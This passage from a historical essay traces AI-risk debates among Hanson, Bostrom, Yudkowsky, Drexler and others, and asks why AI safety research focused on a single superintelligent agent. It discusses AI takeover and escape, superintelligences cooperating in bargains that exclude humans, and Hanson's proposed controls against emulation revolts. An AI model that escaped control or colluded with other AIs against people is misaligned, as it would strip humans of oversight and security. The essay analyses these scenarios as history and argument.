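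Owning capital doesn't restore the lost motive. A worker has to be alive to work, but shares pay the same dividend to a thief.

Shulman also argued that most genocides of the previous hundred years involved robbing and murdering an unusually prosperous minority, in countries far less unequal than Hanson's future. "Most" is debatable, since the Armenians of the Ottoman Empire and the Jews of Germany fit the description fairly well, but the Roma and the Maya of Guatemala were poor. The same history is more damaging to Hanson's premise about integration. Many German Jews had fought for Germany in the First World War and married non-Jews. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and lived in the same villages.

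Hanson could fairly reply that such disasters are rare, and that most rich minorities live in peace most of the time. But if his fast emulations lived through a thousand years of their own history in one calendar year, a once-in-a-thousand-years disaster would happen about once a calendar year. Retired humans would need the peace to last through thousands of years of emulation politics to live even a few more years.

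A majority could also take the humans' property without violence. Suppose ten billion humans own half of the world's wealth and a trillion emulations own the rest. If the majority votes for equal shares, the humans' half shrinks to about 1 percent. Shulman thought that even ordinary redistribution of this kind would leave biological humans unable to survive, because an emulation can live on much less than a human body needs. Hanson saw that "one man, one vote" might have to change in a world of copies, but the change would have to deny most emulations an equal vote, and they would then hardly be full members.

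Hanson asked whether any social scientist found Shulman's fears even remotely plausible, and the economist James Miller said he did. Miller imagined ten people on an island with limited food, where each lives longer if the others die. Minds that could live until the universe ran out of usable energy would be in the same position. The example leaves out the ways the islanders could help each other, but Miller's point was that very powerful minds might not need help.

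Hanson also answered that for most of history, huge numbers of poor people have lived beside a rich few without exterminating them, usually in societies that were not totalitarian. He suggested ways to prevent revolts among emulations whose owners were about to switch them off. The owners could fit bodies with devices that disable them, replace workers at staggered times so that they can't rebel together, and hire only minds that stayed loyal in simulated revolts. Other copies of the same person could do the switching off. Some of this might work, but it doesn't fit well with his advice from 1994. A worker who has a remote off-switch, and who got the job by proving that she wouldn't rebel, has much in common with the segregated classes he had said were likely to revolt.

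In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected humans to be marginal in the way that foragers and subsistence farmers are today. Caplan, who quotes the passage on Econlib, thought this a bizarre use of the word "marginalized". The comparison gives humans little reassurance about keeping their property, since farmers and states took most of the land that foragers lived on, usually without paying for it.

### A bargain that leaves humans out

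Hanson has a better argument, which doesn't require the machines to need humans. Powerful minds would want property law to protect them from each other. If they robbed the humans, each would have reason to wonder whether its own property was safe. In a 2009 blog post, "Prefer Law to Values", he advised people to care more about whether robots would obey shared laws than about whether they would want what humans want.

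In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and he expects them to cooperate with each other but not with us. Advanced AIs might be able to inspect each other's code to check that a promise will hold. Humans can't reliably read such code or offer their own minds for inspection. An agreement among the superintelligences could exclude humans without making any of its members feel less secure.

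History offers some support for this. In the nineteenth-century United States, courts enforced contracts between settlers and the settlers' property remained fairly secure, while the government repeatedly broke its treaties with Native American nations. European empires often fought each other during the centuries in which they conquered much of the world.

Some historical cases support Hanson too. The British aristocracy lost its economic lead to industrialists and its political power to voters, but many of its families still own their estates. These families had been part of the legal system from the start, which supports Hanson's advice to bring humans and new minds under one set of laws early. But aristocrats could also go into business or marry a manufacturer's daughter, and humans who fell far behind their machines would have no similar options.

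### Competition without a villain

Bostrom (2004) argues in *The Future of Human Evolution* that even if the machines keep every promise, competition could still destroy what people care about. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks nobody should assume that evolution leads to progress. Our own existence is weak evidence that it does. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, we would still find ourselves on one of the others, because only those would have observers.

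In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads replace their minds piece by piece, as Moravec's did, by outsourcing arithmetic, then language and finally decision-making to specialised programs. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves are less efficient and lose out to their rivals over time. The economy could end up full of highly capable programs trading with each other, with nobody conscious left to enjoy the results. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls such a world "a Disneyland without children".

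In the second scenario the workers are still conscious, but they do only dull, intense work, because friendship and music no longer help anyone compete. Hanson had predicted a milder version of this, in which selection removes pleasures that use more resources than they bring in.

Bostrom considers several reasons why this might not happen. Human-like minds might be efficient if a mathematics program works well only with a language program built to fit it. Play might also survive as a form of advertising, as a peacock's tail advertises its owner's health. But copies don't need to attract mates, and an auditor could check a mind's abilities with fewer resources than the mind would need to display them by telling jokes. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. Bostrom mentions the Kwakiutl chiefs of the Pacific Northwest, who competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

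He thinks we enjoy our present comfort because evolution hasn't caught up with modern life. If people mainly wanted as many descendants as possible, men would queue to donate to sperm banks. Incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, but uploads would make the population grow faster than the economy. A government that promised every copy an income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt.

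A group that enjoys life can lose this competition while keeping everything it owns. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other spends a little on parties and grows by 9 percent. After 500 years, the second group holds about 1 percent of the total wealth. It may be far richer than at the start, but Bostrom still counts this as a disaster because the first group now controls resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

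Markets wouldn't necessarily correct this. The more efficient group might eventually rob the other, or children might give up their parents' tastes. A million people may all want happy minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows her own contribution would make no noticeable difference, so she spends her money on something else.

Preventing joyless competitors from arising would be very hard, since some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom would rather change the incentives. A government could tax minds that outsource everything and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't, so the competition would continue between countries. He concludes that only a singleton could control this competition, because it has no outside rivals.

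His argument doesn't account for how patient a mind might be. Selection acts on what a mind does, and an upload who loves music can work as hard as anyone for a thousand years and then spend the proceeds on concerts. Her love of music doesn't put her at a disadvantage as long as she postpones indulging it. Competition removes her values only if they change while she waits, or if it never ends. Bostrom took the first possibility seriously, because learning and new mental abilities can change a person's goals even when copying is perfect.

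### Horses with savings

In the chapter of *Superintelligence* on multipolar outcomes, Bostrom compares workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because machines did their work more cheaply. Humans have an advantage over horses because they can own things, but Bostrom still describes a possible world in which most people are "idle rentiers" who scrape by on savings or state support and can't afford the wonderful medicines that exist.

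*Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, considers that outcome unlikely because humans would do quite well if they had some investments and nobody stole their property or talked them out of it. This seems right about people with savings. In an economy that doubles every 18 months, $10,000 that kept pace would become about $1 million in ten years. But according to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorer half of humanity owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth. Many of them would have nothing to invest when wages fell.

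Bostrom also doubts that a world with many powers would stay that way. Copies that share one set of goals could act together as a single "superorganism", and rival powers might sign a treaty strong enough to bind them all. On this view, a singleton could still form some years later even if Hanson is right about the takeoff.

### Burning the cosmic commons

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) describes a race in which competitors use nearly everything they gain to stay ahead. Colonists send "seeds" to other stars, which he calls "oases". A seed that lands builds a colony, which gathers resources and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so whoever arrives first gets it.

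The average number of new colonies that each colony at the front founds is

G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has available for seeds at launch, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. If a colony can afford a million seeds and one in a million survives, G is 1.

Hanson shows that G must fall to 1 at the front of the expansion. Suppose a colony there could found two new colonies. It could instead launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and found just one that gets further ahead. After many generations, only the descendants of colonies that made this choice are still in front, so colonies there put any surplus into speed.

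Tougher seeds become very valuable. If one seed in a trillion survives, halving the danger at every point of the trip raises the odds to one in a million, because a seed is then as likely to survive the whole trip as it previously was to survive half of it. Halving the danger again raises the odds to one in a thousand. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as much on a seed that was twice as tough.

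The waste comes from the lack of property rights. If the colonists could agree in advance who would get each star, they could send a few slow, safe seeds and live on the rest of their resources. In the example, they lose 999,999 seeds for each one that lands. Colonists who fall behind still have their ancestors' values, so they hurry after the front instead of building anything that lasts. In a mailing-list summary of the paper, Hanson predicted "large numbers of used-up oases and crashed seeds".

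Hanson built the model partly to explain why we see no aliens. A wave of colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left a few stars like ours untouched. The model assumes that all colonists share the same preferences, that technology has stopped improving, and that selection has acted for a very long time. He thought its most serious omission might be slower waves of colonists with different values, who could use what the first wave left behind. A second wave at 79 percent of the first one's speed would cover about half as much space in the same time, so a good deal might survive the colonization.

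*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) gives a friendlier explanation of why we see no aliens. In its models, selection favours cooperation and fairness when extra resources bring diminishing benefits. A farmer gains less from her tenth field than from her first, so she has less reason to fight for it. But this result depends on what the colonists want. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggested that evolution should favour minds that value each gain as much as the one before, until they own nearly everything.

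In a later essay on the space frontier, Hanson (2008) wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. In nature, the genes in one body work together, as do the members of a tribe, but nothing coordinates all the tribes.

### Three kinds of loss

In Yudkowsky's disaster, a single machine kills everyone, takes all their property and fills the universe with something worthless. These three losses can also happen separately. People could live comfortably on their dividends while machines made every important decision, a possibility that researchers returned to in 2025. Machines could kill everyone but still create things of value, such as wonderful music. Or the last humans could willingly turn themselves, one improvement at a time, into Bostrom's joyless workers.

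The four writers disagreed about which of these would be a loss.

| Writer | Humans killed | Humans poor or powerless | Human values replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Not a loss, if it is painless and our mind children live on | Poverty is a loss; losing control is not | Unclear |
| Drexler | A loss | A loss | Not treated separately |
| Kurzweil | A loss | Hardly a loss, if machines look after people well | Not a loss, if people choose to change |
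| Hanson | A loss | Poverty is a loss, but savings can prevent it; losing influence is not | Mostly not a loss |

Moravec wanted the robots to share our values but expected competition to erode everyone's, so his position on values is hard to classify. Hanson advised readers who didn't want to be copied to get used to leaving a "rich but marginalized lineage". He also observed that farming seemed immoral to hunters, and industry to farmers, and he expected emulations to shock us in the same way. That is a fair warning against trusting our first reactions. But the comparison doesn't fit Bostrom's first scenario, because the programs there, unlike the farmers, would have no lives to enjoy or regret.

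Drexler had the most reason to fear a world of many powers, because he considered the loss of freedom a disaster even if nobody died. Hanson's argument isn't much reassurance to someone who shares that view, since it would at best show that humans will have an income.

### The dangers of the cure

Bostrom ends his 2004 paper by warning that a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, such as a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. In the paper where he defines "singleton", he says that one could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could solve coordination problems that may be unsolvable in a world of many independent powers.

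Caplan examined the risk of a lasting world totalitarian government in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the same 2008 volume as Yudkowsky's. He argued that totalitarian states have softened partly because their leaders die and are replaced by less fervent believers, and partly because their subjects can see that people abroad live better. Medicine that stopped ageing would remove the first cause, and a world government would remove the second. Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government would arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand.

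Shulman thought that a group with noble aims could gain control of the world and then drift towards the position of a secure elite like the one that governs North Korea. In the debate, he imagined such an elite choosing between sharing the future with everyone and keeping it for themselves.

A singleton that kept its original aims perfectly could instead preserve its founders' moral errors. If the governments of 1700 had formed one and protected their values from all later change, slavery might still be legal everywhere. Bostrom wanted his singleton to allow experiments and step in only when an experiment threatened its constitution. But somebody would still have to decide which kinds of mind to subsidize and which to ban. Enforcing those decisions would take a lot of surveillance, since anyone with enough computers could make forbidden copies in private.

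There is a good case for delaying the choice of whether to form a singleton, because a world with many powers can still unite later, while a bad singleton may never end. The case is weaker if Hanson is right about how fast change would come, because within a few years most of those making the choice might be copies that selection had already changed.

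## Why did AI safety circles organise their work around a single agent?

AI safety circles probably organised their early work around a single agent because the group that began the work had set out to build one. Arguments for a local takeoff brought in more people, and one mind with one goal is a neater research problem than a whole economy. The large grants came too late to explain the choice. Any account of motives beyond the reasons people wrote down at the time is inference, because the record mostly covers dates, conference programmes and sums of money.

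### From a mailing list to an institute

Many of the people involved knew each other from the Extropians mailing list. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Drexler and Minsky as prominent members, and notes with surprise how much of the modern debate about AI and extinction the list had already covered in 1996. Evans (2022), in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, traces the AI risk movement to a teenager who joined the list in the nineties.

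The teenager was Yudkowsky. In November 1996, list members read a *Fortune* interview with a man who spoke highly of nanotechnology. Several talked about introducing him to the group, but nobody contacted him, so Yudkowsky (1996) wrote him a letter headed *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*. He complained that "the concept of actually DOING something" seemed foreign to the others, and told the man that technologies for enhancing intelligence would be far more powerful than nanotechnology.

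In *Raised in Technophilia*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls growing up with the idea that people who feared new technology were nearly always wrong. He first doubted this in 1997 or 1998, when other technology enthusiasts argued that defence against molecular nanotechnology would be easy, and some imagined unassailable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond doesn't stop a nuclear weapon, and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end of the argument, he had noticed for the first time that intelligent life from Earth might not survive. He still planned to build AI as fast as possible, but his reason was now that it had to arrive before nanotechnology.

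Yudkowsky told the list in late 1998 that he wanted "to beat the nanotechnologists", and that he would trust an AI over any human. Billy Brown, another member, answered that even a fairly simple assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so progress would come in small steps and no group would get far ahead. Brown didn't trust any single being with unlimited power, and thought people would be safer with a large community of near-equals who could restrain each other. Yudkowsky had discussed the singularity with Hanson and Vinge that September, in an exchange collected in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). He therefore knew the case for many minds ten years before he debated Hanson on a blog.

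In March 1999 the Singularitarians, who wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible, opened their own mailing list. The announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), restricts the list to "specific efforts and immediate choices" and rules out futuristic debate. In 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a design called "Coding a Transhuman AI" in time for a gathering of Drexler's Foresight Institute. Two months later, on 27 July, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

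The new institute, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, began with the goal of speeding up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI might not have humane values, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. A participant's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, dates his interest in Friendly AI slightly earlier, to around the start of another mailing list in February 2000. Either way, he was planning to build an AI before he tried to make one safe.

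*Creating Friendly AI* came out during this change of course, and the rival writers received it warmly. Yudkowsky (2001) circulated a draft on the Extropians list for comments. In May, Kurzweil's website published *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the theory. The finished version of *Creating Friendly AI*, launched on 15 June, has praise from Drexler at the front.

### Summits and schools

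In 2006 the institute joined Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel in founding the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference first held at Stanford. More than 800 people attended the fourth, which Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) covered in October 2009, and a weekend ticket cost $498.

Judging by the programmes on MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, the organisers don't seem to have tried to hide other views. Of the four futurists, only Moravec is missing. Kurzweil took part every year from 2006 to 2012, while Yudkowsky is listed in only five of those seven years. Drexler spoke about nanotechnology in 2006. Hanson spoke in 2009 and 2012, the second time about his society of emulations, and two other speakers in 2009 discussed how to emulate a brain.

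Sharing a stage with Kurzweil caused confusion about Yudkowsky's views. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admits that his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a follower of Kurzweil. Yudkowsky had already tried to separate his views from Kurzweil's in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007). He found that people were using the word "singularity" for three different theories.

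| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, so we can predict when inventions will arrive | Kurzweil |
| Event Horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent can predict what those minds will do | Vinge |
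| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can design minds that are smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, until physical limits stop the process | Good, Yudkowsky |

The last strong claim depends on how many others each improvement triggers on average. If the number is 0.9, one discovery leads to about ten in total and the process stops, but if it is 1.1, the total can grow without limit.

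Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict the computers of 2099. She would be claiming to know what superhuman minds will do, which the Event Horizon school says is impossible. She would also be assuming that progress will keep its human pace after machines take over the research, which contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

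This is a useful way to sort claims about speed and prediction, but it leaves out the number of minds. An intelligence explosion could run through a whole economy, as Moravec and Hanson expected, but the essay doesn't mention them or Drexler. A newcomer who learned the subject from it would have seen Kurzweil's smooth curves as the main alternative to Yudkowsky's view, and might never have asked whether the explosion would happen inside one project or across thousands.

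### Oxford takes up AI

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes a small group with three salaried researchers besides the director. Its first big project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, which is closer to Kurzweil's interests than to Yudkowsky's. In 2007 it held a workshop on brain emulation, and a technical roadmap followed in 2008. A conference on global catastrophes that year had Yudkowsky among the speakers, but AI was only one of several topics.

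FHI also started Overcoming Bias in November 2006 as a group blog about clear thinking and the future. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily for long periods, and he and Hanson held their 2008 debate there. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the core of a new community site, LessWrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

AI became a main subject at FHI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI kept growing. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and passed around an early manuscript, and over the next two years it hired two technical AI safety researchers. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, published in 2014. One of the book's fifteen chapters covers multipolar outcomes, and most of its discussion of control is about making a single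 superintelligence do what people want.

### Did people find the takeoff argument convincing?

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky writes that he pictures one extremely powerful AI produced by a very fast takeoff because he thinks this is the most likely outcome. Sandberg's account of how Bostrom's chapter grew suggests that Bostrom found the problem harder than he had expected. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* says that thousands of people followed the 2008 debate and compares its standing among transhumanists to that of the Lincoln-Douglas debates.

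But the view didn't originate in the debate, because Yudkowsky had made the single AI his default seven years earlier. Arguing didn't settle the matter for everyone either, since the audience at the 2011 rematch split almost evenly. In 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky still called the growth of self-improving intelligence an open problem.

The institute didn't always include a local takeoff in its case, either. Muehlhauser (2012), writing as its director, argued that human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that an intelligence explosion would then probably produce vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything we value. A reader could accept all three claims and still expect Hanson's economy of many competing minds.

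The number of people at the institute who believed the argument is a poor measure of its strength. Believers were concentrated there partly because anyone who thought Hanson had won the debate had little reason to take a job there.

Yudkowsky also argued that people should prepare for a single agent even if one was unlikely. An engineer designing a toll bridge assumes far more traffic than the accountant does, because a bridge that can carry tanks can also carry minivans. Similarly, an AI that stays friendly when it has nanotechnology and no equals would probably stay friendly when controlling traffic lights. He added that a faulty traffic AI might threaten a few million drivers, while a superintelligence would threaten everybody. By his calculation, a 0.1 percent chance of losing all six billion people alive in 2001 was equivalent to losing six million for certain. He said he didn't take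 such arithmetic literally, but he thought people should prepare for the larger disaster even if it was much less probable.

This argument works against traffic lights but not against the rival futures. Drexler's dictator with replicators could also kill billions of people, and so could an uprising in Hanson's economy. When every scenario threatens everyone, the stakes are no reason to choose one over another, so the choice depends on how likely each one is and how much anyone can do about it.

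### A problem that fits on a whiteboard

The central difficulty with a single agent is how a machine can repeatedly rewrite its own code without changing its goals. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes Yudkowsky's work as a search for a theory of agents that keep stable preferences while they modify themselves.

By 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had turned part of this into mathematics.

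1. An agent takes an action only if it can prove, within some system of mathematics, that the action serves its goal.
2. It wants to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true.
3. If the successor uses the same system of mathematics, the agent can't get that assurance. A theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove in general that its own proofs are reliable.
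4. The agent can approve a successor that relies on a weaker system. But that successor can approve only a weaker one still, and so on down the line.

A clever student could start work on problems about a single agent in an afternoon, without a laboratory or a government contract. From 2013 to 2018, MIRI worked mainly on foundational problems of this sort and ran workshops for mathematicians. The topic suited the people who were available, and their work then attracted others like them. I infer this from the kind of research they did, but I would be surprised if the topic's appeal had played no part.

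However, Hanson's future was at least as easy to formalise. His model of growth had a production function and numerical answers in 1998, when Friendly AI had no equations. Economists could have spent a decade extending it to cover property law and revolts. Ease of formalisation therefore helps to explain why mathematicians and programmers liked the single agent, but not why the field was made up of them.

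Yudkowsky also knew that assuming a single AI made the problem easier. *Creating Friendly AI* includes a table of cautious and incautious assumptions, which lists "Monolithic, singleton AI" as incautious. A cautious designer would plan for many different AIs, perhaps a whole society of them, because one unfriendly AI among millions could do severe damage. Yudkowsky was cautious about how fast an AI would improve and how powerful it would become, but not about how many there would be. He could reasonably have answered that anyone who can't get one mind right won't get a million right. But if a population of AIs could keep its own members in check, as Drexler hoped, studying one mind on its own would miss the main safeguard.

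### Work for a few people

The single-agent account also gave a small group something to work on. In his summary of the later debate with Christiano, Alexander explained that a fast takeoff leaves no time for trial and error, so the theory has to be ready beforehand, and whoever builds the first AI can apply it without lobbying anyone. A slow takeoff gives governments and companies many chances to change course, so the useful work is mostly in policy. An institute with a handful of staff could hope to write a theory but not to steer Congress.

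The institute made this preference explicit in the contents list of *Creating Friendly AI*, which marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and selective support for safer projects with a plus. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules passed by Congress would be "completely unworkable", and calls the neglect of politics a fundamental error. Yudkowsky may well have been right about Congress in 2001, when hardly any legislator had heard of the subject. But he expected politics to fail, which gave him another reason to concentrate on a future in which politics didn't matter much.

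He also argued for putting AI ahead of other technologies. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a summary of the book, Alex_Altair explains that an AI, unlike a nanomachine, can have a conscience, and that a friendly one could help with every later danger. Delay would make things worse, because faster computers let people with less understanding build an AI by brute force but don't make it easier to give that AI good goals.

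Yudkowsky's approach attracted newcomers partly because it offered a plan. The LessWrong post *How to get that Friendly Singularity* says that opinions about the singularity varied enormously, but describes his approach as a tenuous consensus "because no-one else has a plan".

That was unfair to Drexler, who had published plenty of plans and co-founded the Foresight Institute to promote them. But his active shields and fact forums needed governments to cooperate, so the institute could do little more than recommend them. People could easily follow Hanson's advice to buy shares without the help of a research institute.

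I think the history from 1996 to 2001 best explains this focus. Yudkowsky kept his plan to build a superhuman AI while his reasons for it changed. At first he thought it would be wonderful, then that it would arrive before grey goo, and finally that a friendly one would protect people from an unfriendly one. A group that plans to build one AI will naturally ask how to make that AI safe, rather than ask about the wider system it will be part of. Yudkowsky's memoir supports much of this, since he writes that he found new reasons for old plans. But he wrote it after he had come to disapprove of his younger self, and it doesn't show why people who never wanted to build an AI, such as Bostrom, reached a similar emphasis.

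### Rivals who saw less to prevent

Moravec thought robots should inherit the world, so his readers had no obvious reason to set up an institute to prevent this. Kurzweil expected an open market to produce AI that reflected human values. Anyone frightened by either future had to look elsewhere for help, and there were few options in the 2000s. This may have led some people to Yudkowsky's account, but I know of no one who gives it as their reason for choosing his account over Moravec's or Kurzweil's.

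At most, this explains what happened to two of the four pictures, Moravec's and Kurzweil's. Drexler was very alarmed, and Hanson offered practical advice even though he expected most people with savings to do well. The explanation only partly fits Kurzweil, because he wrote at length about dangers and his website helped to publicise Friendly AI.

Yudkowsky's career also shows that enthusiasm for superhuman AI needn't last. In 1998 he was as enthusiastic as Moravec, but within five years he was running a programme to prevent it from going wrong. Moravec's readers could have shifted their focus in the same way and asked how to make machines worthy of the name "mind children". Perhaps they didn't because Moravec thought the outcome inevitable, and people are hard to organise against something they believe will happen anyway.

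### Nanotechnology loses its standing

In the late 1990s, nanotechnology was the danger Extropians argued about most urgently, and they saw AI partly as a means of dealing with it. After Smalley's attacks, fewer scientists took Drexler's assemblers seriously. The American government's nanotechnology funding went mostly to chemistry and materials rather than assemblers. This would have made it harder to find a job studying the dangers of assemblers.

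This is a weak explanation for the rise of the single agent because Yudkowsky was already ranking intelligence above nanotechnology in his 1996 letter, five years before Smalley's article. When he set out the single-agent account in full, in the chapter published in 2008, he still relied on Drexler's machines to give the AI physical power. If people had dropped Drexler's future simply because the chemistry looked doubtful, they should have doubted that part of Yudkowsky's account too.

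Besides, AI safety had almost no scientific standing. Amor Mundi's hostile blog post *Superlatvity Exposed* (2009) said that Kurzweil, Drexler and Moravec were "not taken seriously" outside their own circle, and was even ruder about Yudkowsky. This is one critic's opinion, but nobody at the time could plausibly have chosen AI safety for its respectability. The loss of standing probably helps explain why no large field grew up around Drexler's replicators, but it doesn't explain much about why people who turned to AI pictured one agent instead of an economy.

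### Money and platforms

The single-agent account had some practical advantages. Yudkowsky wrote an enormous amount, for free, on a site where readers could join in, and they could stay involved through LessWrong after they had finished reading. His institute employed people to develop the theory. The longevity blog Fight Aging! called Thiel the institute's adviser and patron in 2006, and Forbes reported in 2009 that he had donated more than $100,000.

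Kurzweil, however, had a far larger audience and money of his own. Hanson wrote for the same readers as Yudkowsky, kept the blog when LessWrong split off, and had a professor's salary. Neither man's picture of the future won, so attention and a secure income were not enough. Neither had an organisation that recruited researchers to work on his picture, and Hanson mostly worked on his alone.

The dates of the large grants also suggest that money wasn't the original cause. FHI received about £4 million in its first ten years, according to Sandberg's figures. About 60 percent came from a fund set up by the technology writer James Martin, who was interested in the century's challenges generally, and 20 percent from a reinsurance company that wanted help with catastrophe models. FHI's income rose sharply only after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million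 in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and by July 2022 had given MIRI more than $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. These grants made the field much larger, but they came too late to have caused the book.

Some of the institutions' other decisions make it unlikely that they deliberately favoured one view. Hanson was a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from its early days. Drexler worked there for years, and FHI lists his *Radical Abundance* among its own books, beside *Superintelligence*. Its *Archived Papers* includes reports on AI that he wrote in 2019 and 2021. In 2013 MIRI edited the whole debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky into a free book, which includes hundreds of pages of Hanson's objections and treats his posts the same way as Yudkowsky's.

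But an institute can welcome critics without putting them in charge of the research. When FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, it asked them to work on controlling superintelligent machines. It also published the roadmap for brain emulation, but Sandberg says that field stayed small and specialised. The other pictures could receive less work without anyone suppressing them, because a new researcher can improve on existing papers much more easily than she can start a new field. A small early lead can therefore grow even if everybody is fair-minded.

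### Did AI safety inherit its picture from transhumanism?

Some critics think the important cause is older. By 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres had coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping belief systems: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things a human mind can) grew out of these movements, which have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that racism and contempt for disabled people survive in the project, and that its leaders talk about safety to escape responsibility for the harm they already do. They want researchers to build systems that have defined tasks and that engineers can test.

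In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, but accepts that companies such as Microsoft and Google also want profit. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker treats Kurzweil's singularity and Yudkowsky's fear of AI as products of one faith, in which technology will either solve every problem or end the world. He thinks the science behind both is poor and that the faith mainly serves the billionaires who fund it.

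Defenders have replied that the label is too broad. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* asks whether it is at all informative about the people it covers. In 2023 the sociologist James Hughes and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh objected that it erases left-wing transhumanists and makes movements that often quarrel look like a conspiracy. Gebru and Torres could answer that people who disagree about a lot can still share assumptions, which a historian may study.

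The critics are right about much of the intellectual history. Yudkowsky learned his futurism among Extropians and circulated *Creating Friendly AI* to them first. But Hanson and Drexler belonged to the same circle, and Moravec had close ties to it. Globaia, which has published a digest of the TESCREAL paper, puts Kurzweil and Yudkowsky under the same heading. Because this influence was present in all five cases, it can't explain why Yudkowsky's picture came out ahead of the other four.

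If anything, the Extropians' politics should have favoured Hanson, since they were mostly libertarians. He offered them a market full of competing minds, while Yudkowsky offered a single machine with nearly absolute power. Brown's 1998 reply shows how badly the list could receive Yudkowsky's idea, and Yudkowsky worked hard to make it acceptable. In *Creating Friendly AI* he describes a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as the operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make killing or altering people without their permission as impossible as breaking a law of physics, and would otherwise leave them free. He argued that humans should distrust concentrated power because they evolved to abuse it, but that an AI need not have this tendency. Libertarian readers could therefore accept a single ruler that guaranteed everyone's liberty, if they believed somebody could build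 it correctly.

Ancestry better explains what all five writers had in common. They all assumed that a mind could run on a machine, and nearly all of them wrote as though inventors and investors would determine the future. Moravec gave voters a part and Drexler wanted public hearings, but none of the five asked what trade unions or people in poor countries wanted. A different circle in the 1990s might have produced a sixth picture, so it is fair to complain that the range of options was narrow. That complaint applies to Hanson's economy as much as to Yudkowsky's machine.

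### Does the history show who was right?

People can study a real danger for poor reasons. A geologist may choose a volcano because it is near her house, but that has no effect on whether it will erupt. If the single agent attracted researchers because it suited programmers with no political influence, that doesn't make a local takeoff any less likely. Gebru and Torres's history can't refute it either, since an AI that escaped its makers would be just as dangerous whatever ideas had influenced them.

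The causes affect how much weight an outsider should give to agreement among experts. Many researchers joined a field that already had its central problem, at institutes whose founders knew each other, so agreement among a hundred of them is much weaker evidence than it would be if each had independently compared all five pictures and chosen the same one. The same caution applies to the neglect of the alternatives. Hardly anyone worked on Hanson's economy for twenty years, but that is no better evidence against it than a large following would have been in its favour.

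## Which parts of the rival pictures did AI safety research later take up?

AI safety researchers adopted many ideas from Moravec, Drexler and Hanson, and far fewer from Kurzweil. For about twenty years they mostly borrowed individual ideas, such as Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and used them in their account of a single superintelligent agent. From about 2019, some also began to study worlds in which many AI systems work, trade and govern, often without mentioning earlier descriptions of such worlds.

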